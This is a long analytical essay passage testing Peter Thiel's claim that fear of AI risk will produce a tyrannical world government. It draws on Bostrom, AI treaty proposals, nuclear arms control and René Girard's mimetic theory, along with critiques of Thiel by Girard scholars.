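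Thiel repeated the main claim to Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, his friend Joe Lonsdale quotes him as saying that people's "default political solution" to all these risks is "one-world governance".

Thiel attacked AI safety researchers during a series of four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, recordings of which leaked. In the first, on 15 September, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to SpaceDaily. His examples were the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, an AI safety institute that Thiel had once funded. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes the second lecture, in which he added Bostrom to these examples and called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist"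 who argue for world government.

Thiel also published two essays, written with Sam Wolfe, in the religious magazine First Things, but both mention AI only in passing, and neither names Girard or discusses AI regulation. *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025) reads four works of fiction as a debate about science and the Antichrist. In one, the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages an alien attack that kills millions of people, and the Americans and Soviets form a world government to protect the planet. Thiel and Wolfe write that this man knows "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026) argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw signs of the Antichrist in a liberal theologian, Hans Küng. Thiel's attack on people who want to regulate technology is in the lectures, although Lichtenberg (2026),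 in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, treats the July essay as such an attack.

In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome. In *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, Bove (2026) reports that Italian politicians called Thiel's ideas scandalous, and that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, described Thiel as above all a political theologian. On 30 June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel criticised Pope Leo XIV, who had called for AI regulation and issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

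### The argument in five steps

Put together from these statements, and mainly from the Hoover interview, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept a world authority that promises to prevent it.
2. To stop AI, that authority would have to watch everyone who might build it.
3. Nothing outside a world authority could check its power, and nobody could escape from it.
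4. If the authority holds back technology, economic growth will stop, and people who fight over a fixed amount of wealth will end up with a dictatorship.
5. The authority would therefore be at least as dangerous as the technology, so people should look for a way to avoid both.

Thiel relies on Girard's view of crowds only for the claim that a world authority would have no check. He also supports that claim with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, so it could hold without Girard. Because his other claims draw on ordinary political and economic reasoning, they can be tested without settling whether people copy one another's desires.

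### Whether fear leads to a world state

In 2024 Cowen objected to Thiel that countries seemed more likely to fall into disorder than to unite. He found it very hard to imagine China taking over India, for example. Thiel replied that he would have agreed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he expected chaotic terrorism all over the world. Instead, he said, there was little terrorism, and the Patriot Act brought far more monitoring of people and their money.

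The Patriot Act is a good example of fear increasing a government's power. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which *Reason* compares with Thiel's lectures, the economic historian Robert Higgs described how governments acquire powers in an emergency and give back only some of them afterwards. But the Patriot Act increased the power of one national government. When Covid spread in 2020, frightened people likewise turned to their own governments, which closed borders and competed for masks and vaccines.

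Nuclear weapons are a better test, because both the fear and the proposal for a world authority were widespread after 1945. The 1946 short film *One World or None* told Americans that international control of atomic energy was a matter of life or death. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Also in 1946, the United States proposed that an international body should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, and no world government has formed in the eighty years since, but there has been no nuclear war.

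*Voyages to the End of the World* gives another example that weakens the argument. Thiel and Wolfe write that President Kennedy revived the one-world idea in a speech in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The three governments had agreed out of fear to limit one dangerous activity, and they remained as independent as before.

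One of Thiel's older arguments helps explain why the world state never arrived. In *The Straussian Moment* he dismissed Hobbes's social contract because people don't negotiate in the middle of a fight. But in San Francisco he predicted that the Antichrist would use Leviathan, Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state, to dominate the world. If enemies can't negotiate a national government while they fight, the United States and China are unlikely to negotiate a world one. A conqueror could impose one without their agreement, but then the world state would result from conquest, and fear of AI would only be the excuse.

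Thiel might not accept any of this as a test. When Cowen asked what he would watch to judge whether the West was muddling through, Thiel said he didn't think it was "a really empirical question". His warning may still be a good reason to look closely at emergency powers, but it can't be a forecast if no evidence could count against it.

### What Bostrom wrote

Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom had published a short essay in 2019 on how to stop all the risks of AI. The essay, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is about dangerous inventions in general. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (inventions that do good) or grey (inventions that do both good and harm). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

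Thiel's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. If one person in a million would use it, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 bombers. Even if teachers and psychiatrists changed the minds of 99 per cent of them, the remaining 80 would be enough to destroy most large cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always want to cause destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the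 world's population.

Bostrom thinks that general protection against every possible black ball would require much stronger policing and global governance. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that sends pictures and sound to monitoring stations. He considers this protection a reason to develop such powers, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. People who value privacy have reason to be alarmed by that conclusion.

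But Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He doesn't recommend setting up a world government or handing out the tags. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a single world order could fail everywhere at once. In a 2002 paper he had already listed a repressive world regime among the threats to humanity's future, 22 years before Thiel asked Cowen for it to be added. Thiel is right about what Bostrom thinks would be needed if the hypothesis were true, but he leaves out that condition.

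### Watching people and watching chips

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that stopping AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Stopping the household bomb would require that much surveillance, but the most capable AI models are very hard to build in secret. Training them takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and only a few companies can make the chips. An inspector could therefore look for such training by starting with chip sales and power supplies, and would not need to monitor almost anyone's keystrokes.

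Thiel's claim is more plausible over a longer period, because the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were reducing it by a factor of about three each year. If a dangerous AI model takes 100,000 chips to train today, at that rate it would take about 410 in five years and two in ten, even if chips got no better. Inspectors would then have to visit small offices and eventually private homes.

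Governments could slow the fall in training costs by restricting the research that makes training cheaper. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would do this. It would also ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would affect universities and small companies but hardly any private citizens. The restrictions on research come closer to what Thiel fears, because an official would have to decide which ideas people may pursue.

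Supporters of such a treaty would say it needs to last only until researchers know how to control very capable AI. That answers the worry about small offices and private homes if the research succeeds within a few years. If it takes decades, the treaty's members would have to choose between monitoring more and more people or abandoning the treaty, and Thiel could fairly say he had predicted that choice.

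### A power with no outside

The claim that a world authority would lack any outside check is the most convincing part of the argument. People who dislike a government can sometimes leave, and those who stay can see from other countries that life could be different. Thiel compares a world state to "East Germany with no escape", and expects it would have high taxes because nobody could move away. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar case in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Caplan thought that comparison with freer and richer countries had weakened totalitarian governments, and that a totalitarian world government could last much longer without such neighbours.

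Peter Robinson, who interviewed Thiel for the Hoover Institution, raised the Catholic principle of subsidiarity as a possible safeguard, one that the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule favours. It holds that the smallest unit capable of solving a problem should deal with it, so even a world government would leave most decisions to cities and nations. Thiel replied that a government that treats climate change or nuclear weapons as an absolute danger would not leave them to the city of Palo Alto. That is true of those dangers, but it doesn't show that the same government would also run the schools, though governments with an important task do tend to decide that other matters affect it.

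Thiel also draws on Girard's view of crowds. He says that believers in enlightened reason trust the wisdom of crowds, whereas the Bible teaches that crowds go mad. A world state, he argues, would be "the biggest crowd" and "the biggest bubble". In Girard's scapegoat mechanism, a person can resist the crowd only by standing apart from it, and nobody would stand apart if all of humanity were one crowd. But a state of eight billion people isn't obviously more like a mob than a state of eight million. Girard's crowds are communities whose members watch each other closely, and a small town may fit that description better than a continent.

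Herding is a better reason to keep countries separate, and it doesn't depend on Girard's theory. In the earlier example, one herd in five settled on the worse technology. If the whole world forms one herd, the risk that everyone chooses wrongly is 20 per cent. If five countries choose independently, the risk that all five choose wrongly is about 1 in 3,000, and otherwise the countries that chose badly can copy those that chose well.

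This advantage depends on each country's mistakes harming only that country. Suppose instead that the choice is whether to release a dangerous AI, and that one country's mistake harms everyone. If each of the five independently has a 20 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. Independent countries are then far more dangerous than a single cautious authority. Whether Thiel is right to prefer many governments therefore depends on what kind of accident AI could cause, which he doesn't address in his argument about crowds.

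### Stagnation

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that some technologies are dangerous but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". Without growth, he expects people to become nastier and politics more authoritarian, because one person's gain would have to be another's loss. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman similarly found that Western countries have tended to become more tolerant and democratic as living standards rose, and less so when they stalled. Japan and China are exceptions. Japan has remained a peaceful democracy despite very slow growth since the early 1990s, while China's economy grew enormously under a single party.

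Mimetic theory gives little support to the idea that growth keeps the peace. Dumouchel argued that needs grow along with production, and people who want whatever their rivals have will keep competing even when everyone has more.

The claim that limits on AI would lead to zero growth also depends on the assumption that nearly all progress now comes from AI. Thiel came close to saying so to Douthat, but in the same interview he doubted that AI would be enough to end the stagnation. He has compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s, an estimate that already looks low. A ban on training more capable AI models would leave existing ones in use, and people could go on inventing drugs, batteries and aeroplanes. The ban would prevent a great deal of growth if future AI is as powerful as its developers expect, but then the dangers are probably greater too.

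Thiel has also suggested that stagnation may have kept people alive. He complains about being stuck in decades-old buildings, but in *Apocalypse Now* he wondered whether "going very slow was better than racing towards Armageddon". He said that a world that had kept up the pace of the 1950s might have destroyed itself by now. This is speculative, but it makes it hard for him to treat slower progress as clearly the greater danger.

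### Whether the remedy is worse

In the Hoover interview, Thiel advised people to be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to spend more time on a problem, but it is not evidence of the problem's size. Suppose two dangers would be equally bad, but one has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the other a 1 per cent chance. If thousands of people are working on the first and nobody on the second, the next researcher might do more good on the second, but the first is still ten times as likely.

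Thiel also argues that nobody could reverse a totalitarian world government. Such a government might last a very long time, but some of its subjects would live to see it end, whereas human extinction is permanent. Comparing the two dangers requires estimating how likely each is and how long the tyranny would last. Thiel doesn't attempt this, and says that such risks are hard to measure because there is only one world.

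Thiel wants to avoid both world government and the destruction of the world. The old slogan "One world or none?" seems to leave no alternative to world government, since nobody would choose "none". "Antichrist or Armageddon?" describes the same choice but makes both options sound terrible, which he says encourages people to look for a third way. That is a fair point about slogans, but a new slogan doesn't show that a third way exists. *Voyages to the End of the World* says only that a Christian prays for new miracles, new technologies and "strange new possibilities". In San Francisco, according to Reason, he refused to give a systematic formula and told his listeners to think for themselves.

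### Treaties, inspections and current proposals

Nuclear arms control is a real but imperfect third way. Thiel fears a world state that would rule individuals directly and that nobody could leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, doesn't rule individuals directly, and countries can withdraw from it. Inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build bombs and report what they find, but they can't arrest anybody. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

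North Korea's case also shows the main weakness of treaties. The freedom to leave protects members from tyranny, but it makes cheating easier. Still, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once expected. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of the bomb partly explain this, but the treaty probably helped, and it didn't require monitoring every physicist in the world.

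Treaties between rivals can be narrower still. New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. This history is evidence against the claim that arms control tends to turn into world government.

Current plans for AI are mostly weaker than these treaties. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera,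 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A global framework sounds closer to what Thiel fears, but an overseer that publishes reports has far less power than one that can close a data centre.

MIRI's draft treaty is a harder case. Its members could act against other countries that threatened to build superintelligence, by force if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A country that can't leave a treaty without risking an attack is not free to leave in the ordinary sense. Even so, the treaty's members would remain separate states with their own taxes, courts and armies, and they could stop enforcing it if they no longer agreed with it.

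Thiel's objection is therefore strong against a permanent authority that could force any country to obey it, weaker against a treaty like MIRI's, and very weak against the Paris Call. In his lectures, he groups people with very different proposals together as legionnaires of the Antichrist. An advocate of shared incident reports could reasonably ask how sharing them would lead to the Antichrist.

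### The defence of Thiel, and his interests

A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason who listened to the San Francisco lectures found them surprisingly libertarian. In them, Thiel pointed to an existing system of "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". Governments built this system gradually, and most people barely noticed. Banks report foreign customers' accounts to governments, international payments go through a single messaging network, and American citizens owe tax wherever they live.

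This is Thiel's best evidence that international control can grow without anyone voting for a world state. But governments built much of it to catch tax evaders and people who finance terrorism, so fear of a global catastrophe explains little of it. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* also quotes passages in which Thiel notes that the United States has stayed out of the common standard for reporting bank accounts. This counts against his case, because even a powerful country could not refuse under a world government.

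Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir with Thiel, defends the lectures as a way of thinking. He argues that people need a model before they can reason about an unfamiliar danger, that even a wrong model improves with use, and that nobody has to take the biblical imagery literally. He also recommends listening to Thiel because Thiel recognised the importance of Facebook and Donald Trump before most investors did. One reader responded by asking why an early investment in Facebook should qualify anyone to predict the end of the world.

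Lonsdale makes a more interesting point when he warns that a katechon, Paul's word in 2 Thessalonians for whatever holds back the Antichrist, can turn into the thing it restrains. Efforts to save people from AI could do this, and so could the United States if it came to run a uniform world order. The warning is fair to both sides, and it is more useful than a list of legionnaires because it gives people a reason to watch how any protector uses its power.

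Critics most often complain that the theory suits its author. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose fortune depends partly on Palantir and AI companies. Douthat had suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. Thiel partly conceded the point in San Francisco, saying that companies like PayPal and Palantir set out to be alternatives to government power and "get partially co-opted".

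Thiel's financial interests justify checking each step of his argument, but not rejecting it outright, because an argument can be sound even if it makes its author richer. Lichtenberg's other objection is better. Describing people who want to regulate AI as servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. It also discourages people from asking questions, which Thiel says he wants them to do more.

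The biblical support is also weak. Thiel often calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist, citing a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that verse, destruction suddenly comes upon people as they are saying "peace and safety", and Paul doesn't mention the Antichrist. The verse reads more naturally as a warning against complacency, which would apply at least as well to a company that assures everyone its AI is safe.

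### The race with China

At Aspen, Thiel objected to *Magnifica Humanitas* because it might slow only one side in the race between the United States and China. He argued that American policymakers might listen to Pope Leo but Chinese leaders would not, so the pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed, according to National Catholic Reporter. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the newspaper that the remark reflected a wartime mentality, in which anyone who isn't with us is working for the enemy.

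Thiel had made the same connection in 2024, when he suggested to Cowen that effective altruists who want to stop large language models are doing what China's Communist Party wants. His argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma and has nothing to do with imitation. It is a good objection to one country slowing down by itself, but not to both countries slowing down together.

Thiel also argues that an authority able to make everyone slow down would be a tyranny. His two arguments together rule out almost any restraint, because in his view a limit on AI that binds only Americans helps China, and one that binds everyone helps the Antichrist. A limit that two governments agree on and can check would do neither, so it is the obvious candidate for a third way. If Thiel rejects that too, his narrow path leaves only the option of continuing the race.

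The race could also lead to what Thiel fears. A country that gained a decisive military advantage by building superintelligence first would have the power to rule the world unchecked. Thiel could answer that AI will not be that powerful, as his comparison with the internet implies. But then coming second to China would also matter less, and he would lose much of his reason for objecting to the encyclical.

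Thiel recognizes this danger in other cases. He told Cowen that anything defined by its opposition to something else becomes "mimetically entangled" with it. In his account, anti-communism was the katechon of the Cold War, but after 1989 it turned into a project for governing the world. He has called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. In 2007 he worried that the West would become Osama bin Laden's double if it matched his ferocity in fighting him. By the same reasoning, Americans who race to keep China from dominating the world with AI could end up dominating it themselves, and Thiel doesn't explain why this rivalry should be an exception.

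According to Reason, Thiel used his San Francisco lectures to praise an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". This has the same form as the argument he attributes to the Antichrist, that people must accept measures they would otherwise refuse because the alternative is so terrible. He is much more suspicious of the argument when the danger is AI than when it is communism.

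Thiel once told the Hoover Institution that trade treaties "should always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because such people read the details and hold out for better terms. The advice would apply just as well to an AI treaty with China, where a negotiator as suspicious as Thiel would be useful.

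## Does Thiel's case follow from Girard?

Thiel has called himself a "hardcore, unreconstructed Girardian", but many people who knew Girard or study his work think that Thiel's politics contradict it. Some have argued with him in person. In August 2025 he privately rehearsed his San Francisco lectures for two days at the University of Innsbruck. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, quoting the Austrian magazine Falter, reports that about twenty theologians were invited. Girard scholars discussed the lectures again that November in *Bulletin 86* (2025), the newsletter of their international association, the Colloquium on Violence & Religion.

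### A restrainer that uses force

Much of the dispute is about the katechon, the unnamed power in the second letter to the Thessalonians that holds back a "man of lawlessness", whom later Christians took to be the Antichrist. Wolfgang Palaver, a retired Innsbruck theologian, did more than anyone to interest Girard's readers in the subject. Girard cites Palaver at the end of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning* (1999), according to Experimental Theology's *The Antichrist and the Katechon* (2025). Palaver is a peace activist and conscientious objector who studied Carl Schmitt to argue against him.

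Bullard describes a paper that Palaver gave at Stanford in 1996, with Thiel in the audience. Schmitt had feared that a world state would be the reign of the Antichrist, and he supported Hitler as a katechon, someone who could hold it back. According to Palaver, this backfired because Nazi crimes led other countries to set up the United Nations. Palaver concluded that people who want to shape history can either permit some violence in the hope of postponing worse violence, as Schmitt did, or refuse violence, as Jesus did. He thought only refusal was morally acceptable, even if scapegoating could delay a catastrophe.

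Thiel and Palaver disagreed openly in 2023, when Thiel lectured on the Antichrist to a conference of Girard scholars in Paris. Thiel argued that a world government would suppress people's energies for decades, until they exploded in violence that ended civilisation. When the moderator asked what anyone could do about it, Thiel replied that people should fend off the Antichrist, but that he, like Girard, didn't really give practical advice. Palaver objected from the audience that young people had often asked Girard what to do, "and Girard told them to go to church". Six months later, Thiel was also telling his listeners to go to church.

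Thiel added this advice to his argument without changing the rest. For Palaver, the life of the church is the alternative to putting one's faith in a katechon. Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, explains that a katechon "contains" violence in both senses. It holds violence back and also has violence in it, like a crowd that avoids a general fight by killing one person. Societies may need such a force, but Palaver thinks Christians are badly wrong to treat it as holy. In March 2024, a council chaired by Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, declared the war in Ukraine a holy war and called Russia a katechon.

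Palaver credits Thiel with seeing that a katechon can turn into the Antichrist. He is less impressed by a slogan Thiel had printed on T-shirts, "Don't Immanentize the Katechon", which adapts the political philosopher Eric Voegelin's warning against trying to build heaven on earth. Palaver replies that only God can give heaven, but a katechon has always been a human institution, and that Christians should say so plainly.

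Anthony Bartlett, a theologian and former Catholic priest, also examines the slogan in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. He argues that Girard dismantles the religious justification of violence, so nobody can use his work to justify a violent protector. Bartlett asks whether the katechon, if it is not an actual government, is a divine office that passes from one government to the next, which would sanctify whoever held it. He also notes that Thiel reverses the biblical figure, since the threat in the letter is lawlessness and Thiel fears too much law.

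Thiel could answer that he has not endorsed anyone as the katechon, and he did refuse to say whether Donald Trump was. But Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* reports that, in Rome, he associated the katechon with the emperor Constantine, political order and "founding violence", which Girard spent his career exposing. A katechon that nobody can name in the present also doesn't help a statesman decide what to do. Schmitt did name candidates. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) lists among them the Roman Empire, the Habsburg emperor Franz Joseph and Tomáš Masaryk, the liberal president of Czechoslovakia. These have so little in common that they hardly help anyone recognise the next one.

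### What Girard wrote about restraint

Girard's statements partly support both sides. In *The One by Whom Scandal Comes*, as Palaver quotes it, he writes that the katechon "still retains a little of the old order", and that this remnant is all that prevents unlimited violence, a view Schmitt could have shared. But in the French edition of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*, Girard writes that the apocalypse has been delayed "perhaps above all" by individuals who try to renounce violence and discourage retaliation. The English translation omits this sentence. In *Battling to the End*, he accepts that some political action is legitimate, but thinks politics alone is powerless and that it is "up to each one of us to hold back the worst".

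Palaver presents these passages as a gradual move away from Schmitt. The dates don't quite fit, because *The One by Whom Scandal Comes* appeared in French in 2001, two years after *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*. Girard seems to have believed at the same time that force keeps some violence in check and that renouncing retaliation matters more. Bartlett is therefore right that Girard never made the restrainer holy. But Girard thought a world with no restrainer would be worse, so Thiel isn't inventing Girard's interest in the subject.

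Girard and Thiel differ more over what the katechon restrains. In the passages that Palaver quotes, Girard fears uncontrolled violence, while Thiel fears a world state. The two fears coincide only if a world state would produce the violence, as Thiel claimed in Paris. That claim has some basis in Girard, who thought people could no longer make a lasting peace by uniting against a victim. A world state would also have no foreigners for its subjects to hate, so they might turn on each other. But Girard thought every modern society had lost this way of making peace, and existing rivals with nuclear weapons could cause the violence sooner. If a treaty stopped such rivals from escalating, it would restrain violence, as Girard's katechon does.

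### Whether Thiel makes scapegoats

Thiel's description of AI safety researchers and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as legionnaires of the Antichrist sounds like the kind of accusation Girard taught people to distrust. In *The Scapegoat* (1982), Girard listed the signs by which a historian can recognise persecution. One is the belief that a few people, even quite weak ones, can harm the whole of society. Thiel's account of Thunberg, who was 22 when he gave the San Francisco lectures, comes close to this.

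The rest of the scapegoat mechanism is missing. No community has united against AI safety researchers, and some people who run AI companies agree with them. Thiel also didn't pick the researchers arbitrarily, since Bostrom did write about global surveillance, though with conditions that Thiel leaves out.

Girard scholars find a much clearer case of scapegoating in JD Vance, whose political career Thiel financed. Vance has written that Girard's theory of the scapegoat made him reconsider his faith. During the 2024 election campaign, he spread a false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. Bullard quotes Dumouchel's reaction: "Either you didn't understand Girard, or you're a liar." The Haitians were poor newcomers who had not done what Vance accused them of. Thiel's accusation resembles a persecutor's in scale, but his targets are public figures who can answer him,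 and most of them have published the opinions he attacks.

Thiel could also draw on Girard to reply that the most dangerous crowds today unite in the name of victims. In *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*, Girard argues that concern for victims has become the one value nobody dares to reject. He writes that the most powerful movement against Christianity therefore adopts this concern and tries to outdo Christians at it. He links this movement with the Antichrist, who boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver. People who believe they are defending victims can then persecute others with a clear conscience. Girard told the Stanford reading group in 1993 that "the only way you can be violent is against the violent ones", according to Leslie, who taped the group.

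Applied to AI, the reply would be that safety researchers speak for everyone alive and everyone who might be born later, the largest imaginable group of victims. A government that acted on behalf of so many could treat any opponent as an accomplice to mass murder. This danger is real, but Girard's remark to the reading group applies equally to Thiel, who attacks the researchers on behalf of people a future tyrant would oppress.

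Girard's text also offers less support than Thiel's case needs. Girard's examples in that discussion include abortion and euthanasia, but not world government or limits on technology. He advises readers to take the drama out of the word "Antichrist", because it refers to something quite ordinary. In a 1996 paper that Leslie quotes, he called the danger real but said people should not exaggerate it, since the world had so far absorbed a great deal of globalisation without giving in. In the same paper, he warned of an opposite kind of totalitarianism, which openly despises concern for victims, as the Nazis did, and which he expected to return. Leslie acknowledges that Thiel opposes this kind of totalitarianism in China, but complains that Thiel dwells only on the left's misuse of victims.

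Palaver applies the test to Thiel's critics as well, and Bullard got the impression that he worried she was scapegoating Thiel. Palaver was due to debate Thiel at the Vienna Festival in 2026, but the plan caused an uproar in Austria and the debate did not take place. Geets and Grissemann (2026) interviewed him afterwards in *Er sollte Peter Thiel herausfordern*. He complained that the media now use words such as "fascism" far too freely, but he also called Thiel's radical individualism "anthropologically false". In Girard's theory, nobody's desires are entirely their own.

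### Explaining Thiel by imitation

Several critics have used Girard's theory to explain Thiel himself. Leslie compares him with Paolo and Francesca, the lovers in Dante's *Inferno* who begin their affair by copying a romance they are reading together. Leslie thinks Thiel likewise found a part he could play in Schmitt, Strauss and the historian Oswald Spengler. Leslie also thinks having an enemy matters more to Thiel than who the enemy is. In his 2004 essay, Thiel called Islam the "providential enemy of the West", but in 2023 he said that he was no longer scared of Islam and that the real enemy was Xi's China. This looks like Girard's account of rivalry, in which the object matters less and less. Thiel could also have changed his mind for ordinary reasons, since China was far stronger by 2023 and fewer Americans were thinking about Al-Qaeda.

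Palaver's diagnosis is simpler. He told Bullard that he had observed in Thiel "traces of deep fear" of death and terrorism, along with a need for protection. Thiel warns that frightened people will accept a dangerous protector. If Palaver is right, the warning also applies to Thiel, who helped found the surveillance company Palantir two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Even if these readings are accurate, they don't show that Thiel is mistaken. People can take a belief from someone they admire, or hold it out of fear, and still be right. Palaver himself learned much of what he thinks from Girard. A more useful question is which of Thiel's conclusions come from Girard.

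*Le cas Peter Thiel* (Lawtoo, 2026) traces the ideas in Thiel's essay *The Straussian Moment* to their sources. Nidesh Lawtoo, a scholar of imitation, points out that the essay's problem, how to fight terrorists without becoming like them, comes from Girard. But its solution, more spying, comes from Strauss, and in the later lectures Thiel's model for the Antichrist is Schmitt. "Girard is not Thiel," Lawtoo insists. Girard never lost faith in democracy, whereas Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Lawtoo still considers Thiel probably Girard's most influential heir, and thinks he has both used the theory creatively and abused it.

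The philosopher of technology Yuk Hui also connects Thiel with Schmitt. According to 421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Hui's *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) describes Thiel as reviving Schmitt's political vitalism, in which a ruler's living will overrides the machinery of law in an emergency. This fits Thiel's 2004 proposal for secret coordination among intelligence services, but it fits his Antichrist lectures poorly, because in them he fears emergency powers. *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence* also coins the term "dark Girardianism" for a politics that manages sacrifice instead of giving it up. The term describes Vance's story about the pets better than it describes Thiel, who rejected Schmitt's remedies as too violent for a nuclear age.

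The Franciscan priest Paolo Benanti went further in *L'hérésie américaine* (2026), an essay published as Thiel arrived in Rome, and accused Thiel of heresy. But the heresy he describes is partly political, a revolt against the liberal consensus that people depend on to live together. Someone could reject that consensus and still be faithful to Girard, though Girard himself was closer to it than Thiel is. Leslie reports that after the attacks of 2001, Girard told Le Monde that the world needed "a more reasonable, renewed ideology of liberalism and progress".

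Thiel's defenders are most convincing when they describe Girard's view of the modern world. Word on Fire's *Tempering Catholic Integralism with Girardian Realism* (2026) credits Thiel's Rome lectures with showing how unstable Girard thought that world was. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* argues that Thiel shares Girard's worry about a counterfeit peace that people accept out of fear, and his suspicion that institutions built to restrain violence may come to dominate. Girard did hold views like these. But the First Things essay also attributes the wish for a world state to envy, since a single authority would absorb every rival, and suggests that people who want to halt AI are hiding spiritual anxieties.

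Envy does not explain the wish to slow down very well. The people who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development already worked for the leading companies, so they had no need to envy them. Girard also thought that envy drives rivalry, so if envy affects AI development at all, the first place to look for it is among the competitors. The essay's answer to Benanti is that his accusations reveal his own "escalating mimetic anxieties", but anybody could say that about any critic. Its remedy for envy is a renewal of the sacraments, because in the Eucharist Christians can give up their envy without a victim. Palaver would have little objection to this remedy, and it gives nobody a reason to build AI faster.

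### What Girard's premises imply about a race

Girard thought that rivals escalate because each responds to the other, so his premises support remedies that interrupt the exchange. Rivals can refuse to retaliate, or they can imitate somebody who will not become a rival. Girard thought Jesus was the best example of such a person. Imitation can also spread restraint. Leslie quotes Girard as saying that mimetic desire can be murderous but is "also the basis of heroism, and devotion to others". If a laboratory delayed a dangerous product, competitors who admired the laboratory might therefore do the same, though the theory does not guarantee it.

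The same premises give little support to two popular strategies. If the United States and China threatened to sabotage each other's data centres, Girard would expect the threats to postpone a conflict and perhaps make it worse, because each threat provokes another. He also would not expect one country to keep the peace by winning the race. In *Battling to the End*, he described the peace that empires impose, including the Roman, Soviet and American versions, as an exhausted falsehood.

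Girard's premises can be used to argue both for and against a common authority. In *Violence and the Sacred*, he explained that when one family avenges a murder, the other retaliates, but a court can end the feud because nobody can take revenge on it. The United States and China have no court above them. In a paper on ethnic conflict that Leslie quotes, Girard also argued that although centralised states start most wars, their collapse causes even more suffering. He compared anarchists to a man who jumps into a lake to get out of the rain. He was defending existing states, not proposing a world state, but he clearly did not share Thiel's view that central power is the greater danger.

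Girard also said that people must above all avoid weakening the differences that still exist between them, because he thought people who grow alike become rivals. This counts against a world state that made every country the same. Palaver tries to satisfy both concerns by proposing that nations accept limits on their sovereignty while remaining distinct. He borrows Pope Francis's image of a polyhedron, a solid whose faces meet without merging. A treaty with inspectors would fit this description far better than a world government or a world divided among empires.

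Such a treaty would still need a way to deal with cheating. In Girard's account, a court can punish a murderer because it is much stronger than the murderer's family, but no inspectorate could be that much stronger than a nuclear power. If the other members punished a great power for building forbidden AI, it might retaliate, and if they did nothing, others might cheat too. Girard's theory explains well why punishment would be dangerous, but he never explained how to maintain a treaty without it.

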